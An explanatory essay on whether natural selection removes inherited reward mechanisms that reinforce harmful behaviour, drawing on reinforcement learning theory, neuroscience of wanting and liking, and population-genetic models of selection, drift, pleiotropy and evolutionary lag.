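# Does natural selection remove reward systems that reinforce harmful behaviour?

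## What makes a reward mechanism maladaptive

Animals with brains learn largely by reward. Sugar on the tongue, warmth or a successful mating triggers a signal in the nervous system, and the animal becomes more likely to repeat whatever it did just before. Researchers call this trial-and-error learning reinforcement learning. In this field, "reward" means the signal rather than the sugar itself, which is what the word means in everyday speech and much of psychology. The reward function is the rule that determines how much reward each outcome gives. An animal inherits the basis of that rule as taste receptors, nerve connections and brain chemistry, so natural selection can change it over generations.

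Rewards can reinforce behaviour that harms an animal. A taste for sugar leads it to ripe fruit, but where sugar is plentiful, the same taste can make it fat and ill. Whether natural selection removes such reward systems depends on how learning and selection interact, and on what counts as harm.

### Learning within a life, selection across lives

Laboratory mice differ in their taste for sweet things, and part of the difference is genetic. Mice of the B6 strain drink more sweetened water than mice of the 129 strain. *Behavioral genetics and taste* describes an experiment in which researchers bred a short stretch of B6 chromosome into 129 mice. It carried the gene *Tas1r3*, which codes for part of the sweet receptor, and the altered mice drank as much sweetener as B6 mice. Smaller genetic changes have smaller effects. In *Allelic variation of the Tas1r3 taste receptor gene affects sweet taste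 responsiveness* (2020), crossbred mice that had lost one copy of the gene drank less of the 4 to 8 per cent sugar solutions.

A sweet-toothed mouse living in a hedge where brambles are in fruit bites a berry. The sweetness acts as a reward, so the mouse comes back the next night. Within a week it has learned the path and hurries when it smells the fruit. Its pups inherit the receptor gene and the wiring behind it, but not what the mouse learned. Selection therefore acts on the berry habit only through the genes that made the habit likely. The gene variant spreads if the extra sugar helps sweet-toothed mice raise more pups than their neighbours, but it may become rarer if an owl hunts over the brambles.

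Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, describe this arrangement as two nested searches. The inner search is learning: an agent with a given reward function looks for behaviour that brings more reward. The outer search runs over reward functions, and they define the best one as

r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)].

Here h is the whole life history of an agent that learns with reward function r in some environment, F(h) is the resulting fitness, and E is the average over chance and over the environments the agent might meet. The argument requires only that some reward functions do better than others, so it holds even though natural selection does not search exhaustively.

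Only the outer search uses fitness, F. The mouse senses sweetness but has no direct measure of its own fitness. In *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020) call a reward function aligned with evolution when maximising the reward also maximises the agent's fitness. On their account, evolution slowly brings reward into alignment with fitness, but the best reward function keeps changing because other animals also learn and evolve, which changes which behaviour increases fitness.

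### Inherited rewards and learned values

Sweetness is a primary reward, which works without prior learning. The smell of brambles is a secondary reward, which a mouse learns to find exciting because it predicts sweetness. Reinforcement learning researchers call such a learned prediction of future reward a value.

Animals inherit more primary rewards than their bodily needs would suggest, and curiosity seems to be one of them. Singh and colleagues collect evidence against the psychologist Clark Hull's view that all motivation came from drives such as hunger, thirst, sex and pain, or from things an animal had learned to associate with them. Hungry rats will sometimes explore a new space before they eat, and will cross an electrified grid to do it. Monkeys press a bar to look out of a window. The chance to explore also stays rewarding, whereas a learned reward fades unless the primary reward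 keeps following it.

A harmful habit can come from either the reward function or a learned value. A mouse that keeps visiting a bush after a gardener has sprayed it may have a sound reward function and an out-of-date value. A few bad experiences may correct the value, and the mouse's pups will not inherit it. If a mouse's receptors register a poison as sweet, the problem is in the reward function itself. *The Human Sweet Tooth* reports that if a taste cell that normally senses sweetness carries a bitter receptor instead, the animal treats the bitter chemical detected by that receptor as though it were sweet. The reward depends on how the receptors are wired, regardless of what the chemical does to the body.

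Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, argue that an animal could not entirely overcome a bad reward function by learning. Learning needs something to evaluate its results. If the animal learned that evaluator, another evaluator must have guided that learning, and so on without end, unless at least one evaluator is innate and therefore supplied by selection.

### Wanting and liking

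*The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes the rat experiments that led the neuroscientist Kent Berridge to doubt that an animal necessarily pursues what it enjoys. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human infants do, so an experimenter can score "liking" from the face. Berridge's team destroyed 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine, a signalling chemical, in the rats' striatum, a brain region central to motivation. The rats never again ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord, but they still showed the normal "liking" face when the experimenters ran sugar solution into their mouths. Stimulating dopamine systems made rats pursue food harder but did not make them like it more.

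Berridge calls the pull that dopamine provides "wanting", in quotation marks because it need not be a conscious desire. How often "wanting" and liking separate in ordinary life is debatable. *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala* sets out Edmund Rolls's view that genes specify a goal once, and that this produces both the effort to reach the goal and the pleasure of getting it. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) adds that the two separate mostly when drugs or experimenters interfere with dopamine. That seems a fair point about how common the separation is, but it doesn't refute the result in rats.

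Natural selection acts on pleasure only through the behaviour it causes. If two mice behave identically but only one enjoys chasing berries, they leave the same number of pups. So an inherited system could spread even if it made the animal miserable.

### Fitness

Fitness is an expectation about descendants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* describes a wide consensus among philosophers of biology that it is a propensity, like fragility. A fit mouse can be killed by a falling branch before it breeds, just as a fragile glass may never break. Whether a reward mechanism is maladaptive depends on the fitness of the inherited trait, which is roughly the average over all the animals that carry it, lucky and unlucky.

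A reward that makes animals gamble can cause their lineage to grow more slowly than others, even if it doesn't lower their average number of offspring per year. Suppose one lineage doubles every year, while another stays level in odd years and triples in even ones. Both average two offspring per parent per year, but after two years the steady lineage has quadrupled, while the erratic one has only tripled, and the gap keeps widening.

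Relatives count as well, because they carry copies of the same genes. The biologist W. D. Hamilton used the term inclusive fitness for an animal's effects on its own reproduction and on that of its relatives, weighted by relatedness: one-half for a full sibling, one-quarter for a half-sibling, one-eighth for a cousin. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, stress that each offspring should count only once, so a helper's inclusive fitness includes the extra young its help produces but not the extra young it raises because others helped it. This leads to Hamilton's rule, which states that selection favours an act when rb > c, where c is the reproduction the actor loses, b is the reproduction the recipient gains and r is their relatedness. If a mouse finds it rewarding to share a berry patch with her full sister, and as a result has one fewer pup while her sister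 has three more, the reward still spreads, because half of three exceeds one.

### Harm to whom, and when

Calling a reward harmful can mean three different things. A doctor means that it damages health or happiness. A biologist studying a living population means that it reduces the number of descendants in today's environment, while one reconstructing an extinct population means that it did so in the environment where the mechanism evolved.

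An inherited preference can shorten an animal's life by weeks and still be very good for its fitness, as fruit flies show. Lee, Simpson and colleagues (2008), in *Lifespan and reproduction in Drosophila*, kept 1,008 mated females singly on 28 diets and recorded what each ate, how many eggs it laid and when it died. Flies lived longest on one part protein to sixteen parts carbohydrate, but laid the most eggs over a lifetime at one to four. The team then offered 225 other flies a choice of yeast and sugar solutions. In four of the nine pairings, the flies ate the two in proportions that gave the one-to-four ratio. In the other five, the sugar was too dilute, and they ate a higher proportion of protein. *Nutritional Trade-Offs in Drosophila melanogaster* (2025), which compares many such studies, puts the peak for lifetime eggs nearer one to three, still well away from the diet that gives the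 longest life. Lee and colleagues measured appetite and not reward learning, but the same reasoning applies to reward systems.

In a cleaner case, the mouse's sweet tooth gives it a disease that kills it three months early, after its last litter has left the nest. This shortens its life by a quarter but doesn't reduce its number of descendants, unless old mice still help their kin. Selection favours genes that maximise reproduction even at the expense of a long life. *Evolutionary explanations in medical and health profession courses* gives human examples, including atherosclerosis and enlargement of the prostate.

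A trait that evolved because it raised fitness may no longer do so. In *Sex and Death*, Sterelny and Griffiths (1999) distinguish an adaptation, a trait that exists because selection favoured it, from an adaptive trait, one that raises fitness now. Their example is the human appendix, which once housed bacteria that digested cellulose but no longer serves that function. A sweet tooth that evolved when sugar was scarce may have stopped being adaptive, a case of evolutionary mismatch, or it may damage health today without reducing the number of descendants people leave. Obesity figures alone are not enough to show which is the case.

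### The test

A reward mechanism is maladaptive if its carriers leave fewer descendants, in the present environment, than carriers of an available heritable alternative, averaged over everything the mechanism does. The alternative must actually exist, because being able to imagine a better reward doesn't make the current one maladaptive. This definition follows Singer and Parmesan (2019), who in *Butterflies embrace maladaptation and raise fitness in colonizing novel host* call an organism maladapted when other existing forms of the same species are demonstrably better adapted to the same environment. Reeve and Sherman (2001), in *Adaptations*, similarly define an adaptation as the variant with the highest reproductive success among a specified set in a given environment.

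Maladaptation has to be judged relative to an alternative because selection acts on differences between variants. *Causes of maladaptation* (Brady, Bolnick and colleagues, 2019) calls a population absolutely maladapted when it fails to replace itself, and relatively maladapted when its fitness falls short of some point of comparison. In an example from *Conservation through the lens of (mal)adaptation*, a population with a mean fitness of 0.80 has a relative fitness of 0.8 when compared with one at 1.0. The two measures can disagree. The butterflies that Singer and Parmesan studied thrived on a new host plant in logged clearings while six of their traits still suited the old one. Conversely, if every mouse on an island has the same harmful preference for sweet food, the population may die out without selection removing the preference, because there is no other variant to replace it.

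Whether a reward mechanism is maladaptive depends on all its effects and on the alternative it is compared with. Suppose a sweet tooth gains a mouse 0.6 surviving pups through better feeding and loses it 0.2 through the occasional poisonous berry. Mice with the sweet tooth then have 0.4 more surviving pups on average than mice indifferent to sweetness, even though the berries kill some of them. But they have 0.2 fewer than mice that have the sweet tooth and can also smell the poison, so the sweet tooth alone is maladaptive only if such mice exist.

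The average also covers both sexes. Jensen, McClure and colleagues (2015), in *Sex-specific effects of protein and carbohydrate intake on reproduction but not lifespan*, repeated the fly experiment with males included. Females laid eggs fastest at about one part protein to two parts carbohydrate, while males produced the most offspring on a diet much lower in protein. Given a choice, both sexes ate close to one part protein to four parts carbohydrate, and neither reached its own best diet for lifetime reproduction. Jensen and colleagues suspect a genetic conflict between the sexes. An appetite between the two optima could be the best that shared genes can produce, and it would then count as maladaptive only in comparison with a variant that gave males and females different tastes.

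Few studies meet every part of the test. The sweetener experiments included a heritable alternative but did not count descendants. Lee and colleagues counted eggs, but they compared diets rather than inherited appetites. Rats will work for electrical stimulation of their own brains, which shows that a reward can reinforce behaviour with no useful outcome, but this does not by itself show whether rats with a different reward system would leave more young.

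### Two opening positions

One view is that selection must remove motivation systems that harm their carriers. Batali and Grundy argue that an animal whose motivation system favours actions that lower its fitness will tend to perform those actions, and so will be less likely to pass on the genes that specify the system. They conclude that such animals face "strong selection pressure for those systems to be accurate".

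The rival view is that selection has only ever built rough proxies. A mouse's pups arrive weeks after the meal that nourished them, but its brain needs a signal within seconds. Sweetness can stand in for calories, but the mouse can't taste or smell anything that reliably stands in for descendants. Selection improves a proxy only after it has failed, in environments the lineage has already met, and only if a better variant arises. Singh and colleagues add that the reward function that yields the most fitness need not be a copy of fitness, so selection may favour a reward that misstates what an outcome is worth. Batali and Grundy's results partly support this view, since their simulated populations evolved fairly accurate motivation systems that still had systematic distortions, many of them useful.

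Both sides can accept that a reward which lowers fitness is at a disadvantage against a better one, but they disagree about how large the disadvantage usually is and how often a better one exists. A reward that killed every carrier before it bred would disappear within a generation, while one that reduced each carrier's descendants by a thousandth could persist for as long as the species does.

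## Population genetics: how fast selection removes a harmful reward, and what stops it

The less a harmful reward reduces its carriers' fitness, the longer selection takes to remove it. The basic calculation of how many generations this takes needs only two variants of one gene and a fitness for each.

### Time to removal

Suppose that one gene in a population of mice affects how rewarding sugar is. One variant gives mice an excessive sweet tooth and the other gives them a moderate one. The simplest model gives each animal a single copy of the gene, which is true of bacteria but not of mice. Let q be the share of animals with the harmful variant and p = 1 − q the share with the alternative. For every descendant that an animal with the alternative leaves on average, an animal with the harmful variant leaves 1 − s. Geneticists call s the selection coefficient. In the next generation the harmful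 variant's share is

q′ = q(1 − s) / (1 − sq)

where the denominator is the population's mean fitness. Subtracting q gives the change in one generation:

Δq = −sq(1 − q) / (1 − sq)

The LibreTexts open-textbook chapter *One-Locus Models of Selection* derives the same equation for the favoured variant. The product q(1 − q) is largest when both variants are common and tiny when nearly every animal has the same one, so selection removes the harmful variant slowly at the start and at the end.

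The odds of the harmful variant, q/p, behave more simply. They shrink by the factor 1 − s in every generation, so after t generations

q_t/p_t = (1 − s)^t × q_0/p_0

For small s, the natural logarithm of 1 − s is close to −s, and solving for t gives

t ≈ (1/s) × ln[(q_0 p_t) / (p_0 q_t)]

A fall in frequency from 99 to 1 per cent reduces the odds from 99 to 1/99, a factor of 9,801. The natural logarithm of 9,801 is about 9.2, so removal takes about 9.2/s generations. The fall from 99 to 90 per cent takes roughly a quarter of that time.

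Barton (2016) plots the logarithm of the odds against time and gets a straight line whose slope is the selection coefficient, s. If the alternative starts out ten times rarer, removal therefore takes only 2.3/s generations longer. *Selection Notes 2*, course notes from the International Centre for Theoretical Sciences (ICTS) in India, stress that removal time depends on the logarithm of the starting frequency. This holds as long as one copy of the favoured variant is enough to affect fitness.

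Mice and people carry two copies of most genes, so the time selection takes to remove a harmful variant depends on how the effects of the two copies combine. If each harmful copy reduces fitness by the same amount, and s is the loss from having two, removal takes about 18.4/s generations, twice as long as in an organism with one copy of each gene. Some authors instead define s as the loss from one copy, which gives 9.2/s again. According to slides from a University of Washington course, published selection coefficients follow different conventions, so readers have to check how each source defines s.

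Selection takes far longer to remove a recessive variant, which does harm only in animals with two copies. When the variant's frequency is down to 1 per cent, only one animal in 10,000 has two copies and is exposed to selection. Falling from 99 to 1 per cent takes about 108/s generations. In eastern Canada, hunters selected against a recessive colour variant in red foxes. Foxes with two copies are silver, and their pelts fetched three times the price of the others. According to LibreTexts, silver foxes fell from 16 per cent of the population in 1834 to 5 per cent in 1937. The variant declined more slowly, because foxes with one copy had ordinary pelts.

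Researchers also use these formulas to estimate s from a known change in frequency. *Revisiting the Evolution of Lactase Persistence* does so for a variant that lets adults digest milk sugar. Over about 125 generations, the variant rose from 7.8 to 61 per cent among the Toda and from 21 to 67.5 per cent among the Gujjar, two South Asian populations. If each copy has the same effect, those figures give selection coefficients of about 0.047 and 0.033. The starting frequencies are inferred from ancestry, and lower ones would imply stronger selection. Selection from malaria can be even stronger. *Rapid adaptation to malaria facilitated by admixture in the human population of Cabo Verde* studies a protective variant that reached 83.4 per cent on the island of Santiago after 20 generations. If it started between 65 and 75 per cent, as the paper assumes, the same formula gives a coefficient between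 0.05 and 0.10.

### What goes into the selection coefficient

A reward can ruin the animals it captures and still have a small selection coefficient, because s is an average over all carriers, including those that never meet the harmful stimulus. It is roughly

s = e × c × d − b

where e is the share of carriers that meet the stimulus, c is the chance that the reward then draws them into the harmful habit, d is the share of their offspring that captured animals lose, and b is any benefit that the same variant brings elsewhere, as a proportion of fitness. Subtracting b in this way is accurate enough when the effects are small.

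If 20 per cent of carriers in a human population meet the stimulus, the reward captures half of those, and captured people have 10 per cent fewer children, then s = 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.01. In the one-copy model, removal takes about 920 generations, or 23,000 years at 25 years per generation. The other rows of the table change one number at a time.

| Exposed | Captured | Offspring lost | Benefit elsewhere | s | Generations from 99% to 1% | Years |
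|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 10% | none | 0.01 | 920 | 23,000 |
| 20% | 50% | 100% | none | 0.1 | 92 | 2,300 |
| 1% | 50% | 10% | none | 0.0005 | 18,400 | 460,000 |
| 20% | 50% | 10% | 0.5% | 0.005 | 1,840 | 46,000 |
| 20% | 50% | 10% | 1% | 0 | no removal | no removal |

Even if the reward left everyone who fell into the habit childless, the variant would take more than two thousand years to become rare. In the last row, a benefit of 1 per cent cancels the cost, so selection stops removing the variant. If the benefit were 1.5 per cent, the variant would spread even though one carrier in ten still fell into the habit.

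Most of these quantities are hard to measure. A 1 per cent difference in the number of offspring is hard to detect in any wild population, yet over a thousand generations it determines which variant is common. Learning can also protect a harmful reward from selection. If carriers learn to break off the habit early, c or d in the formula falls, and selection against the reward weakens. Simulations of learning agents also produce this kind of shielding.

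### Small populations

Chance can outweigh a small difference in fitness. Charlesworth, in *Population Genetics*, defines genetic drift as evolutionary change from the random sampling of genotypes in a finite population. For example, a storm that drowns half the mice on an islet may happen to spare more of those with an excessive sweet tooth.

Drift outweighs selection when s is below about 1/(2Ne), where Ne is the effective population size. This is the size of an idealised population that would drift at the same rate, and it is usually smaller than the head count. *Genetic drift* traces the threshold to geneticist Tomoko Ohta's 1973 nearly neutral theory. For a reward with s = 0.01, the threshold is an effective size of 50, so drift would protect it only in a very small population. For s = 0.0005, as in the table's third row, the threshold is 1,000, within the range of many island or mountain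 populations.

Below the threshold, a variant's chance of eventually taking over is close to its present frequency, so a slightly harmful reward that 99 per cent of animals already have will probably spread to all of them. The change at the threshold is gradual, so a variant just above it can still spread by luck. But drift is a poor explanation for a harmful reward in a species with millions of breeding animals.

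### New mutations and missing alternatives

Mutation keeps producing harmful variants while selection removes them. *Selection Estimation from Genetic Time-Series Data* combines the two processes in one equation. With s counted as a loss and μ as the chance that a gene copy mutates in a generation, *Selection Estimation from Genetic Time-Series Data* gives a change in frequency of about

Δq ≈ −sq(1 − q) + μ(1 − 2q)

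When the harmful variant is rare, its frequency q changes by about μ − sq per generation. The frequency stops changing at q ≈ μ/s, a level geneticists call mutation-selection balance. If one copy in 100,000 mutates each generation and s is 0.01, the variant settles at one copy in 1,000. A fully recessive variant settles at the square root of μ/s, about 3 per cent of copies in this case.

Such a balance can maintain a faulty reward in a few animals but can't explain one that a whole species shares. It has a larger effect when many genes contribute to the same system. If 1,000 genes affect how a mouse's brain handles reward, and each has a harmful variant at a frequency of one in 1,000, the average mouse carries two of those variants. Most mice would then have some small defect even if selection were working well on every gene.

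At the opposite extreme, every animal has the harmful variant, so q = 1 and Δq = 0, however large s is. For traits that depend on many genes, breeders use the equation R = h²S. S is the difference between the average parent and the average animal, and R is the resulting change in the next generation. Charlesworth defines h², the heritability, as the share of a trait's variance that comes from additive genetic effects. Suppose mice differ in how much they like sugar only because of what they ate as pups. Heritability is then zero, and the next generation will like sugar just as much even if the mice that like it most all die without offspring.

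If a population has no alternative to a harmful reward system, selection cannot replace it until a mutation produces one, and most beneficial mutations are lost by chance. A mouse with a better reward system may still be killed by an owl before it breeds. ICTS derives the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane's 1927 approximation that a new mutation with a small advantage s survives with a probability of about 2s. This assumes a constant population size and random variation in family size. With an advantage of 0.01, about 98 per cent of such mutations are lost.

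Waiting for a better variant of the gene to arise and survive can take longer than replacing the harmful one. In a population with 10,000 copies of the gene, where one copy in a million mutates to the better form each generation, a new mutant appears about once in 100 generations. One in fifty of these mutants survives, so the average wait is 5,000 generations. If the successful mutant has a selective advantage (s) of 0.01, it then needs about (2/s) × ln(10,000), or 1,840 generations, to replace the old variant. The wait shrinks in proportion to population size and would hardly matter for a species with millions of breeding animals. These estimates assume that a single mutation can fix the fault.

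### Benefits and harms from the same genes

A gene often has several effects, which biologists call pleiotropy. When some effects raise fitness and others lower it, they call it antagonistic pleiotropy. In the formula for s, b is the benefit from the effects that raise fitness. When b exceeds e × c × d, the variant spreads despite its harm.

Selection can also keep both variants of a gene. Soay sheep, a feral breed on an island off Scotland, have a gene with a large effect on horn size. Rams use their horns to defend females during the autumn rut. Rams with two copies of the small-horn variant father fewer lambs. Rams with two copies of the large-horn variant survive less well, probably because they lose a lot of weight during the rut, when they spend little time feeding. Rams with one copy of each have the highest fitness, and each variant stays at about 50 per cent.

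LibreTexts sets an exercise on these sheep with round numbers. Rams with two large-horn copies have a 50 per cent chance of surviving to breed, against 80 per cent for the rest. Rams with at least one large-horn copy father 2.5 lambs if they survive, and the others father one. The expected numbers of lambs are therefore 1.25 for rams with two large-horn copies, 2.0 for mixed rams and 0.8 for rams with two small-horn copies. If s₁ and s₂ are the proportional losses of the large-horn and small-horn pairs compared with the mixed rams, the large-horn variant settles at a frequency of

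s₂ / (s₁ + s₂) = 0.6 / (0.375 + 0.6) ≈ 0.62

A gene for a reward could follow the same pattern. One copy might make a mouse an eager forager, and two might make it reckless. Matings between eager foragers would keep producing reckless pups, and selection would not remove the variant.

A variant whose benefits exceed its harms becomes maladaptive only when a mutation arises that keeps the benefits without the harms. It is unclear how often a single mutation can do this, and the frequency probably varies widely. A mutation in a taste receptor can change the response to one group of chemicals, whereas a change to dopamine signalling is likely to affect the pursuit of every reward.

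### Harm after reproduction

Selection against a cause of death weakens with age. Peter Medawar explained why in *An Unsolved Problem of Biology* (1952) by imagining a stock of test tubes that break at random and never wear out. Few tubes reach a great age, so a defect that appears only in old ones affects few of them. George Williams added in 1957 that selection can actively favour a gene that helps early in life and harms later. His hypothetical example was a gene that hardens the bones in youth and the arteries decades later. W. D. Hamilton showed mathematically in 1966 that selection on mortality stays at full strength until the age of first reproduction and then declines.

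In a population of steady size, the result comes to

s ≈ k × R(a)

where k is the share of carriers alive at age a that the harm kills, and R(a) is the share of expected lifetime reproduction that comes after that age. Suppose a reward kills a tenth of its carriers. If it kills them just before they start to breed, s is 0.1, and removal takes 92 generations. If it kills them when only 1 per cent of reproduction is left, s is 0.001, and removal takes 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years for humans. If it kills them after all reproduction is over, s is zero, unless they would still have helped their kin.

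When the damage begins also matters. A habit that kills someone at 60 may have made them a worse parent at 30, and a calculation based only on age at death would leave that out.

### Environments that change too fast

These removal times assume that the harmful stimulus is always present. When the environment varies, the selection coefficients of successive generations add up to the total change in the logarithm of the odds, a rule that *Predicting population genetic change in an autocorrelated random environment* uses to model populations in an automated laboratory experiment. Reducing the frequency of the harmful reward from 99 to 1 per cent therefore requires selection coefficients against it that sum to 9.2.

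The total builds up slowly when s is 0.01. After 100 generations, or 2,500 years for humans, it reaches 1, and the harmful variant has fallen only from 99 to 97.3 per cent. A stimulus that appeared 200 years ago has existed for eight human generations, which is enough to lower the variant only to 98.9 per cent. Biologists call this delay evolutionary lag. An evolutionary mismatch can therefore last thousands of years even though selection opposes it throughout. If the environment then changes back and the sweet tooth becomes useful again, the total starts to fall.

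Random variation in the cost between generations is less of an obstacle. Suppose the cost averages 0.01 but varies independently between generations with a standard deviation of 0.1, so that the harmful reward is an advantage in many generations. After 100 generations, the expected total cost is 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the harmful variant would have become more common in about one population in six. After 920 generations, the expected total is 9.2 with a standard deviation of only 3, so the variant would have become rarer in nearly every population.

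### Extinction before adaptation

The population may die out before selection removes the harmful reward, because a better variant can increase its share of the population while both it and the worse variant decline in number. ICTS shows that a new mutant lineage is certain to die out if its carriers average one surviving offspring or fewer, no matter how much better they do than their neighbours.

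A hypothetical island has 10,000 mice and a newly introduced sweet poison. The 9,900 mice with an excessive sweet tooth leave an average of 0.9 successors each, and the 100 with a moderate one leave 0.95. The moderate mice's share rises from 1 per cent to 50 per cent in about 85 generations, but by then only one or two mice of each kind are left. If the moderate mice had averaged 1.05 successors, the harmful reward would have disappeared and the population would have ended up growing.

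Biologists call the second outcome evolutionary rescue. LibreTexts describes a case in a macaque infected with a virus related to HIV. Twelve weeks after infection, researchers gave the animal a drug that blocks one of the virus's enzymes, and the amount of virus in its blood began to drop. A resistance mutation that was undetectable in week 13 had spread through the whole virus population by week 20, and the amount of virus had recovered. But the virus has a generation time of about a day and an effective population size of about 150,000. Rescue is much less likely for animals with slower generations and smaller populations. Among wild animals that faced misleading rewards, some populations escaped and others did not.

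### Ely's model of accumulated patches

A harmful reward might also persist because later adaptations depend on it. In *Kludged*, the economist Jeffrey Ely (2011) defines a kludge as a small adaptation that compensates for a design flaw without removing it. He asks whether evolution gives any reason to expect efficient decision-making, and concludes that behaviour can stay worse than optimal forever, even if arbitrarily large innovations keep occurring.

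Suppose the mice with the excessive sweet tooth evolve a brake that suppresses their appetite after a large meal. Mice with both traits have a fitness of 0.98, compared with 1.00 for mice with neither. Mice with only the sweet tooth have a fitness of 0.90 because they overeat, and mice with only the brake have a fitness of 0.85 because they starve. A mutant that loses only one trait is therefore less fit than mice with both. If each loss occurs independently once in a million births, both occur together once in a trillion.

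In Ely's model the organism is a set of computational steps under genetic control. Van den Akker (2021), in the blog post *Excuse me [formal address] do you have time...*, quotes the main assumptions from the working paper. In each period the organism has a fixed chance of becoming more complex by gaining two steps, which go wherever they help most given the existing arrangement. If it doesn't grow, mutation may reassign some of the existing steps, with each gene mutating independently with probability μ. Selection keeps whichever version does better at the time. If μ is below 1/6 and the chance of growth is above zero, the organism has a positive probability of never reaching an efficient design.

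A complete redesign needs many genes to change at once, and the number grows as patches accumulate. If the chance of a redesign were 1/10 in the first period, 1/100 in the second, 1/1,000 in the third and so on, the chances would add up to only 1/9, so the redesign would most likely never happen, even with unlimited time.

The condition on mutation is easy to meet, since real genes mutate far less often than one time in six. The assumption that complexity keeps growing is more doubtful, because a lineage whose brain stopped gaining parts would have a fixed number of changes to make and could eventually make them. The theorem also gives a positive probability, not a certainty, so van den Akker goes too far in taking it as proof that "we'll always be kludged". Nor does the theorem give the size of the remaining loss, so a fault that lowers fitness by a millionth would count as a permanent inefficiency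 just as one that lowers it by a tenth would.

Sexual reproduction adds another obstacle. Frenkel, Heller and Teper (2013), in *Endowment as a Blessing*, model people who barter and have two biases. They overvalue what they own, which makes them trade too little, and they forget that others tend to offer their worst goods, which makes them trade too much. At the right strengths the errors cancel, and biased people barter as well as unbiased ones, though each bias harms them in other activities.

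The unbiased type takes over if children copy one parent completely. But if children can inherit each bias from a different parent, many children of an unbiased mutant get only one of the two biases and barter badly. The biased population can then resist the mutant if people barter often enough. Frenkel and colleagues expect such a population to lose its biases only in the "ultra-long" run, through mutants that reduce both biases slightly. In the published version, *The Endowment Effect as Blessing* (2018), biases also survive "for a long period of time" although the unbiased type does strictly better.

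In Ely's model the flaw is permanent because removing it would take a large rearrangement of the organism. Selection does remove the barterers' bias, though very slowly, because each generation of mutants can be slightly less biased. A sweet tooth and an appetite brake can probably both vary by degrees, so they look more like the barterers' case.

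## Mathematical models in which selection favours a distorted reward

Some rewards do not match the value of an outcome because selection favoured the mismatch. An animal can leave more descendants with a distorted reward than with an accurate one if it has poor information, little time to learn, or neighbours that react to what it wants. Economists and computer scientists have modelled several such cases, and in most of them the same distortion can become harmful once conditions change.

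### Why offspring make a poor reward

The most accurate reward would respond only to descendants. Robson and Robalino (2025) explain in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* that this reward would work badly because an animal has too few offspring to learn from. In their example, option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, while option B produces two with probability 1/3 and one with probability 2/3. An animal that responds only to offspring tries each option once, keeps the one that produced more, and picks at random after a tie. It settles on A, the better option, only two-thirds of the time.

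An animal that inherits a liking for A chooses it every time. It averages 1.67 offspring, compared with 1.56 for the animal that experiments, a difference of nearly 7 per cent. In the one-copy model, this difference reduces the experimenters from 99 to 1 per cent of the population in about 133 generations. The inherited liking reflects the reproductive success of many ancestors, so it helps only while A remains the better option.

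### A reward that covers a gap in perception

The economists Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, ask when an animal that already values offspring would still benefit from a reward for an action in itself. Their agent makes one choice, to take an option or leave it. Here p is the chance of success (surviving to reproduce) if it takes the option and q is the chance if it doesn't; neither letter now stands for the frequency of a gene variant. The agent knows only its own estimates, p′ and q′. It values success at 1 and failure at 0, and taking the option gives it an extra reward y, which economists call a utility. In the notation of the computer scientists Korb and Brumley (2015), in *The Evolution of Utility, Or Why Is Sex Fun?*, the agent takes the option, action A, when

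p′ − q′ + y > 0

The best rule would be to take A whenever p − q is above zero. An agent with correct estimates already follows that rule, so it gains nothing from enjoying the act. If its estimates are consistently wrong, the reward that corrects them is

y = (p − q) − (p′ − q′)

Let action A be a trip to eat fatty seeds. A mouse that makes the trip has a true chance of success of p = 0.20, and one that stays in the nest has q = 0.15. The mouse judges the nest correctly, so q′ = 0.15, but it underrates the seeds at p′ = 0.12 because it can't tell what fat will do for pups born weeks later. Its perceived difference is −0.03, so without a reward it stays in the nest. The true difference is 0.05, so the gap between the two is 0.08. Adding a reward of y = 0.08 to the perceived difference gives 0.05, so the mouse goes out and its chance of success rises from 0.15 to 0.20. The reward matches the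 mouse's error of 0.08 rather than the seeds' real advantage of 0.05.

Now a fungus that mice can't taste infects the seeds, and the true p falls to 0.10. The mouse's perception doesn't change, so the sum is still 0.05 and the mouse still goes out. Its chance of success is 0.10, while a mouse without the extra reward stays in the nest and has a chance of 0.15, which makes it 1.5 times as likely to succeed. If every mouse faced this choice, s would be one-third, and the share of mice with the extra reward would fall from 99 to 1 per cent in about 23 generations.

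Selection would remove the reward more slowly, or not at all, if only some seeds were infected. The reward gains 0.05 on clean seeds and loses 0.05 on infected ones, so selection favours it until more than half the seeds are infected. Below that level, the reward still kills some mice, even though it is the best one available.

A single choice doesn't fix the reward at 0.08, since anything above 0.03 would send the mouse to the seeds. It takes many different choices, including some near-ties, to pin the value down. Samuelson and Swinkels show that the best reward satisfies

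E[p − q | p′ − q′ = −y] = 0

When the animal is exactly undecided, taking the option and leaving it should be equally good on average. Only these cases matter, because a slightly larger reward doesn't change the choice of an animal that has already decided.

An animal can overrate an option on average and still do better with a push towards it. Suppose the true difference averages 0.02 plus half the perceived difference. An animal that typically perceives an advantage of 0.10 is overrating the option, whose real advantage is 0.07. But when it perceives a tie, the option is actually better by 0.02. The two options are equal on average when it perceives a disadvantage of 0.04, so the best push, y, is +0.04. If perception carried less information, so that the true difference rose by only a tenth of the perceived one, the best y would be +0.20. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that this is why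 people can't hold off blinking for more than a few seconds, since they are unlikely ever to have reliable information that not blinking is a good idea.

Better perception would make such rewards unnecessary, but it is hard to evolve. A mutation can easily make carrots taste a little better, whereas innate knowledge of vitamin A and its effects would need an enormous number of coordinated changes. Samuelson and Swinkels represent this difficulty by assuming that the agent uses one rule to turn all its signals into estimates. They admit that this assumption is unrealistic, and their result depends on it, because an agent that could process every kind of signal perfectly would need no reward except for success.

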